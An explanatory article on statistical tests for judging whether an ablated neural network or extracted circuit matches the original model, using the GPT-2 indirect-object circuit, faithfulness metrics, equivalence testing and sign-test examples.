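# Statistical tests for deciding whether an ablated network matches the original

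## Ablation, paired scores and the questions a test can answer

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. One of its basic experiments is ablation, in which researchers disable some of the parts, run the network again on the same inputs and compare the results. They often hope to find no change. If a language model still completes a certain kind of sentence correctly after they disable all but a few dozen parts, those parts are a good candidate for an explanation of how it does so. But the output nearly always shifts a little, and by a different amount on each input, so researchers have to decide when two networks count as behaving alike. They can use a statistical test to decide, but not every test can support the conclusion that the networks behave alike.

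### Components, ablations and circuits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention heads move information between token positions, and its MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each position. Both add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, which all later parts read. A component is whichever of these parts a researcher treats as a unit, usually a head or an MLP block but sometimes a single neuron inside a block. Choosing neurons gives far more components. The models that Li and Subramani (2026) study in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

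The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an old, much-studied language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary". The network computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit difference is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here Mary's minus John's. At zero the two names are equally probable, and a difference of d makes "Mary" e^d times as probable as "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts of this pattern, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

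To ablate a component is to replace its output with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. Write M(x; a) for the network's output on prompt x when the researcher forces the component's output to a, and A(x) for the output that the component would normally have. The three common forms, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write out in much this way, are:

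- zero ablation: M(x; 0)
- mean ablation: M(x; the average of A(x′) over many prompts x′)
- resample ablation: M(x; A(x′)) for one other prompt x′, picked at random

Replacing a component's output with zero is the simplest choice, but it is arbitrary, since later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation. They averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar while removing the information about who had already appeared. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. It can delete information, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, or it can "spoof", which means feeding the rest of the network false information. Forms of ablation differ in how much they spoof,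 and a circuit's score can change with the form used.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the Mary-and-John task. Such a circuit can't run alone because its heads need inputs from the rest of the network, so researchers test it by ablating everything outside it.

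Ablation can refer to two different experiments. A researcher can ablate a component, or a whole circuit, to test whether it is necessary, or ablate everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit is sufficient. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that ablating a good circuit should destroy performance, while ablating its complement should maintain it. A match between the ablated network and the original is therefore evidence against the circuit in the first experiment and evidence for it in the second.

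A near-match after a component is ablated shows that the network can work without it, but not that the component normally does nothing. The 26-head circuit includes "Name Mover Heads", which copy the right name into the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all of these at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. It fell by more, 0.46 or 13%, when they ablated everything outside the circuit, which supposedly did not matter.

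An ablation can also raise the score. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports that mean ablation of the main name-moving heads lowered the logit difference by about 0.304, while ablation of the "Negative" Name Movers, which work against the correct name, raised it by 2.270. Adding the two effects predicts a rise of 1.966 when both groups are ablated, but this prediction differed from the observed response by 1.830 logits. Researchers therefore need tests that can detect a change in either direction, and they cannot work out the effect of a joint ablation from separate ones.

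### Why the scores come in pairs

In each experiment, every prompt yields two scores, one from the original network and one from the ablated network, so the design is paired. The analysis uses the paired difference, which is the ablated score minus the original score on the same prompt. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) use the same convention in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. If the original network scores 3.60 on the Mary prompt and the ablated one scores 3.29, the paired difference is −0.31.

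Many write-ups report only two averages, which discards most of the information in the paired scores. The same average difference can come from small shifts on most items, from a few large reversals, or from each system doing better on a different subset, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes about comparisons of AI coding systems. Ablation effects vary a good deal between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effect of ablating individual connections in GPT-2 small on each prompt and found standard deviations often close to half the mean. They also observe that researchers seldom report a measure of uncertainty with their circuits.

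Pairing also buys precision. Some prompts are easy for both networks and some are hard for both, and subtraction removes that shared variation. With n prompts, ablated scores A and original scores O, the variance of the mean difference is

Var(mean difference) = [Var(A) + Var(O) − 2 Cov(A, O)] / n

where Cov, the covariance, is the correlation between the two sets of scores times both standard deviations. An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term. If the two networks' scores are equally spread, the paired variance is simply (1 − correlation) times the unpaired one: a correlation of 0.5 halves it and a correlation of 0.9 leaves a tenth. The formula is in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, whose worked example contains a slip. It takes scores with a variance of 1/12 in each model and a correlation of 0.5, and concludes that pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/9, a saving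 of a third. The formula gives 1/12, a saving of half.

How much pairing helps depends on how similar the two sets of scores remain. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared image models' results on the same pictures before and after various disturbances. For correctness under digital corruptions, the paired variance was about a third of the unpaired variance, which reduces the standard error (the typical error of the estimated mean) by about 40%. Under the most extreme disturbance, the two variances were nearly equal, so pairing gained almost nothing. In ablation tests, pairing should likewise help most when the ablated network still behaves much like the original, which is also when people would ask whether the two match.

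*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the argument with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier, so the ten-point gap would mean more if both had sat the same exam. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowers the gap typical models need for a significant result from 11 percentage points to 8.

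When researchers read logits directly and use zero or mean ablation, the only randomness comes from the choice of prompts. Resample ablation adds more through the choice of the prompt that supplies the replacement activations. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, and the tests are used to draw conclusions about that population. They usually also assume that the questions are drawn independently. Prompts built from a handful of templates may not be independent, and ignoring this can greatly understate the standard error. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

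### The vocabulary of a test

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the researcher will try to reject. This is often a claim of zero effect, for instance that ablation does not change the average logit difference. But Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that one can equally test the hypothesis that an effect has some other size or lies within some range. Equivalence testing depends on being able to test such hypotheses.

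The test reduces the data to one number, the test statistic, which measures how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. Suppose the null hypothesis is zero change and p = 0.03. If the ablation really changed nothing on average, about three such experiments in a hundred would give a result at least this extreme. This does not mean there is a 3% chance that the ablation changed nothing, because the calculation already assumes no change. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

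The significance level is the cut-off the researcher fixes before seeing the data, usually 0.05. If p is at or below it, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. When all its assumptions are met, a test at the 0.05 level rejects a true null hypothesis about 5% of the time.

Power is the probability, worked out before the experiment, that the test will reject the null hypothesis if the truth is some particular alternative. It depends on the size of the true effect, the spread of the differences and the number of prompts. For a paired comparison at the 0.05 level with 80% power, Miller's formula comes to

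n ≈ 7.85 × (variance of the paired differences) / (difference to detect)²

so halving the difference that one wants to detect quadruples the number of prompts.

A 95% confidence interval contains every effect size that the corresponding test would not reject at the 0.05 level. If researchers computed such intervals in many valid studies, 95% of them would contain the true effect, though any single interval either contains it or does not. For comparing networks, the interval is usually more informative than the p-value because it shows how large a change is still compatible with the data.

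### Three questions, and no answer

A researcher who asks whether the ablated network matches the original might mean any of three things.

*Is there a difference?* A difference test takes "no difference" as its null hypothesis. Rejecting it is evidence that the networks differ, but failing to reject it is not evidence that they match. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this confusion one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. It is especially awkward for circuits because running fewer prompts makes the test less likely to reject, so a poor circuit is more likely to "pass".

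*Is the difference smaller than a margin?* No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a researcher can choose a margin beforehand, the largest difference that would have no practical importance. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test, most often two one-sided tests (TOST), is that the true difference is at least as large as this margin. The researcher can claim a match only if the test rejects that hypothesis, which a small or noisy experiment will usually fail to do.

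*How probable is a match, given the data?* Answering this takes a Bayesian analysis, although most people think a p-value answers it. The analysis needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each size of difference is, independently of the new data. Combining the prior with the data gives the probability of, say, a difference within the margin, but readers have to accept the prior to accept that probability.

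Any of these procedures can be inconclusive. In an example from Tomek and colleagues, the difference in heart rate between two small groups of subjects gave p = 0.28, which many papers would report as "no difference". But an equivalence test with a margin of 3 beats per minute did not reject its null hypothesis either, so the data were too weak to support either conclusion. With enough data, both tests can reject, which means that there is a difference but it is too small to matter. A Bayesian analysis is inconclusive when its probability is spread over matching and non-matching values without strongly favouring either.

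### Ten paired differences

A small invented data set makes it possible to compare the procedures. Suppose a researcher ablates everything outside a proposed circuit, runs ten prompts, and subtracts the original network's logit difference from the ablated network's on each. In order of size, the results are

−0.31, −0.22, −0.17, −0.13, −0.08, −0.05, 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.15

Scores got worse on six prompts and better on four. The mean difference is −0.063 logits and the standard deviation is 0.147, so the standard error of the mean is 0.147/√10, or about 0.047. Pairing makes the standard error much smaller here. If each network's scores varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of one logit, differences that vary this little would imply a correlation of about 0.99 between the two networks, and an unpaired analysis would have a standard error of 0.447, almost ten times as large.

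The tests below use two margins, 0.10 and 0.25 logits. A change of 0.10 multiplies or divides the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 1.1, and a change of 0.25 does so by about 1.3. Five of the ten differences lie within the narrower margin and nine within the wider one, but an equivalence test normally concerns the average difference, not each prompt. With ten prompts and this spread, Miller's formula gives a difference test 80% power only if the true average change is at least about 0.13 logits. The actual threshold is somewhat higher because the formula is meant for large samples. A non-significant result on these data would therefore be weak evidence that the average change is smaller than 0.10.

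## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: what counts as matching

Before researchers can test whether an ablated network matches the original, they have to choose how to measure the match. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small shows how much depends on that choice. Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it performs the Mary-and-John task, called indirect object identification (IOI), compared with the whole model. They measured faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the model's. The gap was 0.46 logits, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

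Wang and colleagues set no margin for this gap. Niels and Iván write in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that it only had to be small, "for some definition of small". A naive circuit without the backup and negative name movers scored about as well as the full 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter check. They removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model, then compared the averages again. Removing randomly chosen heads produced only small gaps, but a search for the heads that produced the largest gap found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, even for the full circuit.

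### The same circuit under other ablations

Miller and colleagues re-examined the 87%. They list six choices behind any such figure:

- the size of the units
- whether to ablate nodes (whole components), edges (single connections between components) or complete paths
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

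No two of the seven earlier studies they surveyed had made the same six choices.

The result depended heavily on whether nodes or edges were ablated. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of heads with particular connections, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Heads inside the circuit could then still send their normal output along connections that the circuit leaves out, so in effect they tested a larger circuit than the one they had described. When Miller and colleagues ablated those connections as well, the average recovery rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the whole model did. They argue that a circuit specified by its edges should be tested by ablating edges. By that standard, the relevant figure is 150%, which is further from a match than 87%.

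Resample ablation also gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at those outside the circuit's specification. Prompts that named the eventual recipient second ("John and Mary … John gave", or BABA) scored higher than those that named the recipient first (ABBA). The score rose with the number of three-name prompts used to compute the mean, and about four were enough to reproduce the 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect that a noisy mean from so few prompts pushes the model towards particular wrong names instead of merely deleting information.

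### Ratios of averages and averages of ratios

The 87% is a ratio of two averages. If O is the original score on a prompt and A the ablated score, there are two ways to compute the recovery:

- ratio of averages: mean(A) / mean(O)
- average of ratios: mean(A / O)

Suppose the original network scores 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 2 and 3. Both average 2.5, so the ratio of averages is 100%. But the circuit recovers 50% of the original score on the first prompt and 300% on the second, so the average of the ratios is 175%. The results differ because the ratio of averages weights each prompt in proportion to its original score. Four fifths of 50% plus one fifth of 300% is 100%.

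On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues found substantially higher percentages when they averaged the ratios. Few individual prompts had recovery close to 100%. Recovery across the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

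The outliers are weaker evidence than they look, because dividing by a small original score inflates the recovery. If the original score is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, the recovery is 10,100%, although the scores differ by only one logit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a closely related ratio in GPT-2 small and another small model, Pythia-160M. The worst ratios came from prompts on which the model's own effect was close to zero, even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. The undivided gap tended to be smaller on those prompts. Averaging before dividing does not always help. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a task variant in which the denominator was close to zero and drawing new test prompts could change the same circuit's faithfulness by about 122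 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues' argument is a good reason to disregard the 10,000% figures, but it does not show that the circuit is accurate on individual prompts. In the two-prompt example, neither denominator is near zero, and both scores changed by two logits. It seems best to drop the ratio and analyse the paired differences in logits.

### Five quantities to test

A researcher still has to decide which feature of the paired scores to test. The table lists five candidates and their values in the two-prompt example and in the ten paired differences from the first section.

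| Quantity | Two-prompt example | Ten paired differences |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | −0.063 |
| Median difference | 0 | −0.065 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2 | 0.129 |
| Mean KL divergence, two names only | 0.17 | needs the original scores |
| Agreement on the higher-scoring name | 100% | needs the original scores |

The mean difference is zero because the two paired differences are −2 and +2, even though the result changed on both prompts. Any signed average can miss changes that cancel. Wang and colleagues' gap has the same weakness, because they took the absolute value after averaging.

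A few extreme prompts have little effect on the median difference, but it can miss any failure that affects fewer than half the prompts. If an ablation changes nothing on 60 prompts and reverses the answer on 40, the median difference is zero. The sign test that Shi and colleagues applied to this circuit also ignores the size of each difference.

The **mean absolute difference** averages the sizes of the changes in score and ignores their signs, so increases and decreases cannot cancel. In the ten-prompt data, the mean and median both lie inside the narrower margin of 0.10 logits, but the mean absolute difference is 0.129, which lies outside it. This measure does not distinguish improvement from damage, and it dilutes rare large failures. If one prompt in 100 changes by 5 logits and the rest do not change, the mean absolute difference is only 0.05. Any change in score makes it positive, so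 it is useful only with a margin.

All three measures are based on the logit difference, which compares only two names. GPT-2 small gives the right name 49% of the probability on average, and much of the rest goes to other words. An ablation could shift probability among those words without changing the logit difference, so all three measures could miss it.

**Divergence between output distributions.** The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original network gives token t the probability p(t) and the ablated network gives it q(t), then

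KL = Σ p(t) · log [p(t) / q(t)]

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. However, it can miss a changed answer. With two possible tokens, a shift from 51% to 49% flips the preferred one and has a KL divergence of about 0.0008, while a shift from 99% to 80% leaves the answer alone and has a divergence of about 0.18.

An average KL divergence can also hide bad cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) measured the divergence for each of a million pairs of normal and replacement prompts. On the IOI task and on a task of completing Python documentation, the worst pairs were more than five standard deviations above the mean. These pairs used ordinary prompts from the tasks, not specially constructed attacks.

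**Item-by-item agreement** is the share of prompts on which both networks choose the same answer. It misses every change in confidence that does not flip a choice, so the two-prompt example gets 100%. With two candidate names, the disagreement rate is also the churn, the share of prompts on which exactly one network is right.

High overall agreement is weak evidence of a match when the model is almost always right. A rule that always chose the correct name would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts and reproduce none of its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit behaved much like that rule, matching 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of its errors. The errors it missed were at least partly systematic,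 since restoring 63 combinations of a head and a token position raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts, while agreement on correct choices fell by 0.41 percentage points.

Different quantities can also rank circuits differently. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated search methods. KL divergence favoured the circuit with worse answer agreement on held-out prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. They treat agreement as the better guide to behaviour, but they measured both scores under resample ablation. The result leaves open which score is closer to the model's real mechanism.

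### How researchers measure faithfulness now

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, adds a baseline to the ratio:

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)]

Here m is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that does no better than the empty one scores 0, and one that matches the full model on m scores 1. The benchmark fixes the replacement prompt for each test prompt, so all competing methods use the same ablation.

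Mueller and colleagues note that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals, and they score each separately. Both scores use a curve of f against circuit size, measured at ten sizes from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. A circuit with 150% recovery raises its method's CPR but worsens its CMD, so it counts as a mismatch only under CMD. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the best method reached a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the same two metrics.

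These scores rank search methods across many circuit sizes, so they do not show whether one particular circuit matches the model. Papers also still differ in how they average. Zhang and colleagues divide one average by another, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) computes the ratio for each prompt and then averages. When one average is divided by another, changes that cancel across prompts still give f = 1.

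Studies of individual circuits often use a fixed threshold instead. *GKnow* (2026), on gender bias, looks for the smallest circuits that recover at least 80% of the model's performance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, look for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 on the task, which measures good performance rather than similarity to the original. The result can depend on the threshold. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in a standard model and an adversarially trained one. The two circuits were the same size at a threshold of 85%, but the adversarially trained model needed substantially fewer edges at 90% and 95%.

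### What a verdict applies to

Even with a well-chosen quantity, a test result holds only for the kind of ablation used. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces the connection's value with an identical one from another input, so nothing changes and the connection can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the connection has to be included. Both results are correct, because only zero ablation tests whether the circuit needs information that is the same for every input.

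Two procedures called "mean ablation" may also preserve different information. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, which preserved the information that a name should come next. Gao and colleagues averaged over the model's whole pretraining data, so a circuit has to supply any such context itself. For the IOI circuit, Zhang and colleagues obtained a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.644 with resample ablation and 0.906 with replacement constants trained to keep the output close to the model's.

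The choice of prompts also limits what a match can show. Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, using a subject-verb agreement task. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group shared almost no edges with those from the other. A match on one set of templates may therefore be weak evidence of a match on another wording of the same task.

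One remedy is to vary the ablation and report every result. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for fixed sets of heads, using one form of removal and two directions of patching. Another remedy is to state the conditions in the claim. For the IOI circuit, such a claim would be that node-level mean ablation, with means from three-name prompts, lowers the average logit difference by 0.46 on prompts from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates.

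## Six published circuits under a sign test

The sign test is the simplest paired test. It ignores the size of each paired difference and records only whether the ablated network did better than the original on that prompt. If the two networks match, each should do better about half the time. Shi and colleagues built a test on this idea and applied it to six circuits from earlier papers. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model match, so it is a difference test, although they call it an equivalence test. A circuit passes when the test fails to find a difference.

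Two of the six circuits are synthetic. They come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know exactly which parts do the work. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes the share of x's so far. Researchers found the other four circuits in trained models:

- induction, in a two-layer model: continue a sequence that appeared earlier, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs"
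- greater-than, in GPT-2 small: complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
- docstring, in a four-layer model: predict the next argument name in a piece of Python documentation
- IOI, in GPT-2 small: the 26-head circuit for the Mary-and-John task

### From wins to a p-value

Let Δ be the paired difference on a random prompt. The null hypothesis is

|P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

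where ε is a tolerance, which Shi and colleagues set to 0.1. A circuit therefore counts as a match if it would beat the model on between 40% and 60% of all prompts of this kind. The test statistic is the distance between the observed share of wins and one half:

t = |wins / n − 1/2|

The test is two-sided, so a circuit that outperforms the model on 90% of prompts is as far from a match as one that outperforms it on 10%.

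If prompts are independent, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a possibly biased coin. The null hypothesis allows any bias between 0.4 and 0.6, so Shi and colleagues calculate the p-value at the edge, 0.6, where a matching circuit is most likely to produce a lopsided result. (An edge of 0.4 gives the same answer.) The p-value adds up the probabilities of all counts k that lie at least as far from one half as the observed count:

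p = Σ C(n, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(n−k), over all k with |k/n − 1/2| ≥ t

In the ten paired differences from the first section, the ablated network won on four prompts, so t is 0.1. Every count except five wins is at least that far from one half. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 gives exactly five heads in ten flips about 20% of the time, so p is 0.80 and the circuit passes. Setting the tolerance to zero gives the ordinary sign test, with p = 0.75.

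### The verdicts

The table shows the win shares and the verdicts on the paper's three strict tests. The independence test examines what is left after researchers remove the circuit, and the minimality test checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections.

| Circuit | Share of prompts won | Match with the model | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | left out | pass | pass | pass |
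| Tracr, proportion | left out | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 0.03 | fail | pass | pass |
| Greater-than | 0.07 | fail | fail | fail |
| Docstring | 0.10 | fail | fail | disputed |
| IOI | 0.24 | fail | fail | fail |

The caption of the paper's results table has the ticks and crosses backwards. According to the caption, a tick means that the test rejected the null hypothesis and a cross means that it did not, which would imply that the four circuits from trained models match their models and the two compiled ones do not. But the appendix states that none of those four passed the equivalence test, and that not rejecting the null counts as a pass in the independence test. The p-values for independence also indicate that a tick means a pass, since the induction circuit has a tick and a p-value of 0.669, while the IOI circuit has a cross and a p-value of 0.01.

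Shi and colleagues give no p-values for the win shares. They took their experimental settings from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the search method ACDC and used 50 IOI prompts from a single template. If Shi and colleagues also used 50 prompts, the IOI circuit won on 12 of them, which gives a p-value of about 0.013.

The four failures are more trustworthy than the passes. When its assumptions hold, the test wrongly fails a matching circuit at most 5% of the time, so a failure is evidence that the circuit and the model do not win equally often. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) cite the paper in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* as evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests. The design supports that use, but it would not support claiming that a circuit matches the model because it passed.

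### Why a pass means little

Suppose a circuit wins on 6 prompts out of 20. Its win share is 0.3, well outside the tolerance, but it passes because p is about 0.26. At the same win share, p falls to about 0.10 for 15 wins in 50, 0.025 for 30 in 100 and 0.002 for 60 in 200. The circuit performs equally badly in all four experiments, but it passes the two smaller ones and fails the two larger ones.

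The test has little power when there are few prompts. A circuit that would beat the model on 30% of all possible prompts does not match it. With 20 prompts, this circuit still passes 89% of the time, because the test rejects only if the circuit wins on at most 3 or at least 17. With 200 prompts, it passes about 10% of the time. With six prompts or fewer, no circuit can fail, because even six losses out of six give a p-value just above 0.05. With the ten paired differences, a circuit could lose on eight of the ten prompts and still pass, with p = 0.18.

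Whether the IOI circuit passes also depends on the number of prompts. With 25 prompts, its share of 0.24 would be 6 wins, which gives p ≈ 0.07, so the circuit would pass.

Passing a circuit that does not match the original network is a Type II error, the failure to reject a false null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that a circuit's defender hopes neither the equivalence test nor the independence test will reject the null hypothesis, and that they did not study this error. The omission matters little for the four circuits that failed, but it would matter a great deal to anyone using the test to certify a new circuit, especially if they checked results as they arrived and stopped when those results favored the circuit. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) builds on this kind of testing with measures of uncertainty that remain valid when researchers test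 adaptively.

Large, careful projects have made this mistake before. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated published experiments, including some that had found no effect. It counted a null result as replicated if both the original and the repeat were non-significant, and 11 of 15 null results met that criterion. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, object that researchers can "virtually always" meet this criterion by making the second study very small, and that it doesn't limit how often they falsely claim that an effect is absent.

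Pawel and colleagues re-analysed the same 15 results with a true equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is the mismatch. Only 4 passed, even with a margin they describe as generous, and the other 11 were inconclusive. In one inconclusive pair, both studies estimated a large effect, but from too few subjects for either estimate to be significant. Getting back to 11 successes would have required a margin of more than two standard deviations, which they call unrealistic.

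### Small differences and exact ties

More prompts would fix the low power, but the sign test would still ignore how large the differences are. A circuit that scores 0.001 logits below the model on every prompt has a win share of zero and fails. A circuit that scores 0.01 logits higher on half the prompts and 5 logits lower on the other half has a win share of 0.5 and passes, although it is useless on half of its task.

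A win share doesn't measure how far a circuit falls short of the model. In the ACDC paper's experiments, the IOI circuit had an average logit difference of 3.24, about 79% of the model's 4.11. A win share of 0.24 would be equally compatible with an average loss of 0.05 logits or of 3. Shi and colleagues write that all the circuits except IOI are "much worse" than the model. The win shares show that those circuits lose to the model more often than IOI does, but not that they lose by more.

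Win shares also rank the circuits differently from *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, which tested the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits. That paper reported failures on ordinary prompts only in IOI and docstring, but greater-than has the lowest win share of the three. The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other, but a researcher who relied on win shares alone would probably have worried about the wrong circuit.

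The tolerance of 0.1 gives some protection against trivial differences. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make a negligible effect statistically significant. An ordinary sign test has the same problem, since with enough prompts it will reject a win share of 0.49. Shi and colleagues' version will not, because 0.49 is within the tolerance. But the tolerance applies to how often the circuit wins, so the test can still reject a circuit that loses by a tiny amount on every prompt.

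The test also handles ties badly. The statistic counts only prompts on which the circuit scores strictly higher, so a tie has the same effect as a loss. The compiled Tracr circuits perform identically to their models by design, so they tie on every prompt and get t = 0.5, the largest possible value. On ten prompts, the formula gives them a p-value of 0.006, so the test would reject a perfect copy. Shi and colleagues left these circuits out of their win-share table for this reason, explaining that the null hypothesis is true but the sign test does not apply. But their null hypothesis, as written, is false for an exact copy, because the probability that the copy scores higher is zero. The Tracr circuits receive ticks for matching the model because of how they were built, not because they passed a test.

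The fault also affects circuits that tie on only some prompts. If a circuit ties on 30% of prompts and splits the rest evenly with the model, its win share is 0.35, which is outside the tolerance.

The usual remedy is to drop the ties. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) do this in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust*, where they compare successive versions of a self-improving AI system on pass-or-fail tasks. They count only the M tasks on which exactly one version succeeds. Their p-value is the probability that M tosses of a fair coin give at least as many heads as the wins they observed, or 1 if the two versions never differ. The Tracr circuits would pass a two-sided version of this test.

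With ties dropped, the sign test checks whether the differences between a circuit and its model favor one side, regardless of how many prompts differ. Suppose the two get the same result on 990 of 1,000 prompts, and the circuit loses on the other ten. The test counts only those ten losses, so the two-sided p-value is 0.002 and the circuit fails despite agreeing with the model 99% of the time. This matters most for right-or-wrong scores, where ties are common. Logit differences from a trained network rarely tie exactly.

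### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also propose tests that they describe as more flexible. Instead of asking whether the circuit matches the model, the sufficiency test asks whether it comes closer to the model than random circuits do. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the circuit's distance from the model, the average over prompts of the squared difference between their scores.
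2. Build a random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit has a chosen number of edges, and compute its distance in the same way. Repeat this until there are 100 random circuits.
3. Count how many of the random circuits are further from the model than the candidate is.
4. Test this count against the null hypothesis that the candidate beats fewer than 90% of all such random circuits.

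A candidate that beat exactly 90% of them would win at least 95 of 100 comparisons with probability 0.058, and at least 96 with probability 0.024. A candidate therefore needs at least 96 wins to pass at the 0.05 level.

This design avoids the main faults of the sign test. The null hypothesis is now the one researchers hope to reject, so a small experiment makes it harder for the circuit to pass. With 28 random circuits or fewer, the circuit would fail even if it beat all of them. The squared differences account for size, and gains on some prompts cannot cancel losses on others. An exact copy of the model has a distance of zero, the best possible result.

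*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a related check in which the network is random instead of the circuit. Researchers randomize the network, for example by scrambling its weights, then apply the same interpretability method and see whether the explanation fits just as well. If b of B random networks do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), which cannot fall below 0.0099 for 100 draws. With the same formula and 100 random circuits, a candidate that beats 96 of them gets 5/101, or 0.0495. The threshold therefore happens to be the same, but the null hypothesis is different, namely that the candidate is itself a random draw.

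A candidate circuit compared with random circuits of its own size only has to be better than an arbitrary piece of the network. Shi and colleagues made the test harder by using larger random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were still significantly closer to the model than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% as large.

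Very large random circuits often contain the candidate circuit, and those that do should perform about as well as it does. If the candidate is the part of the network that performs the task, the share of random circuits that rival it should be close to the share that contain it. Shi and colleagues found that the induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the docstring circuit did.

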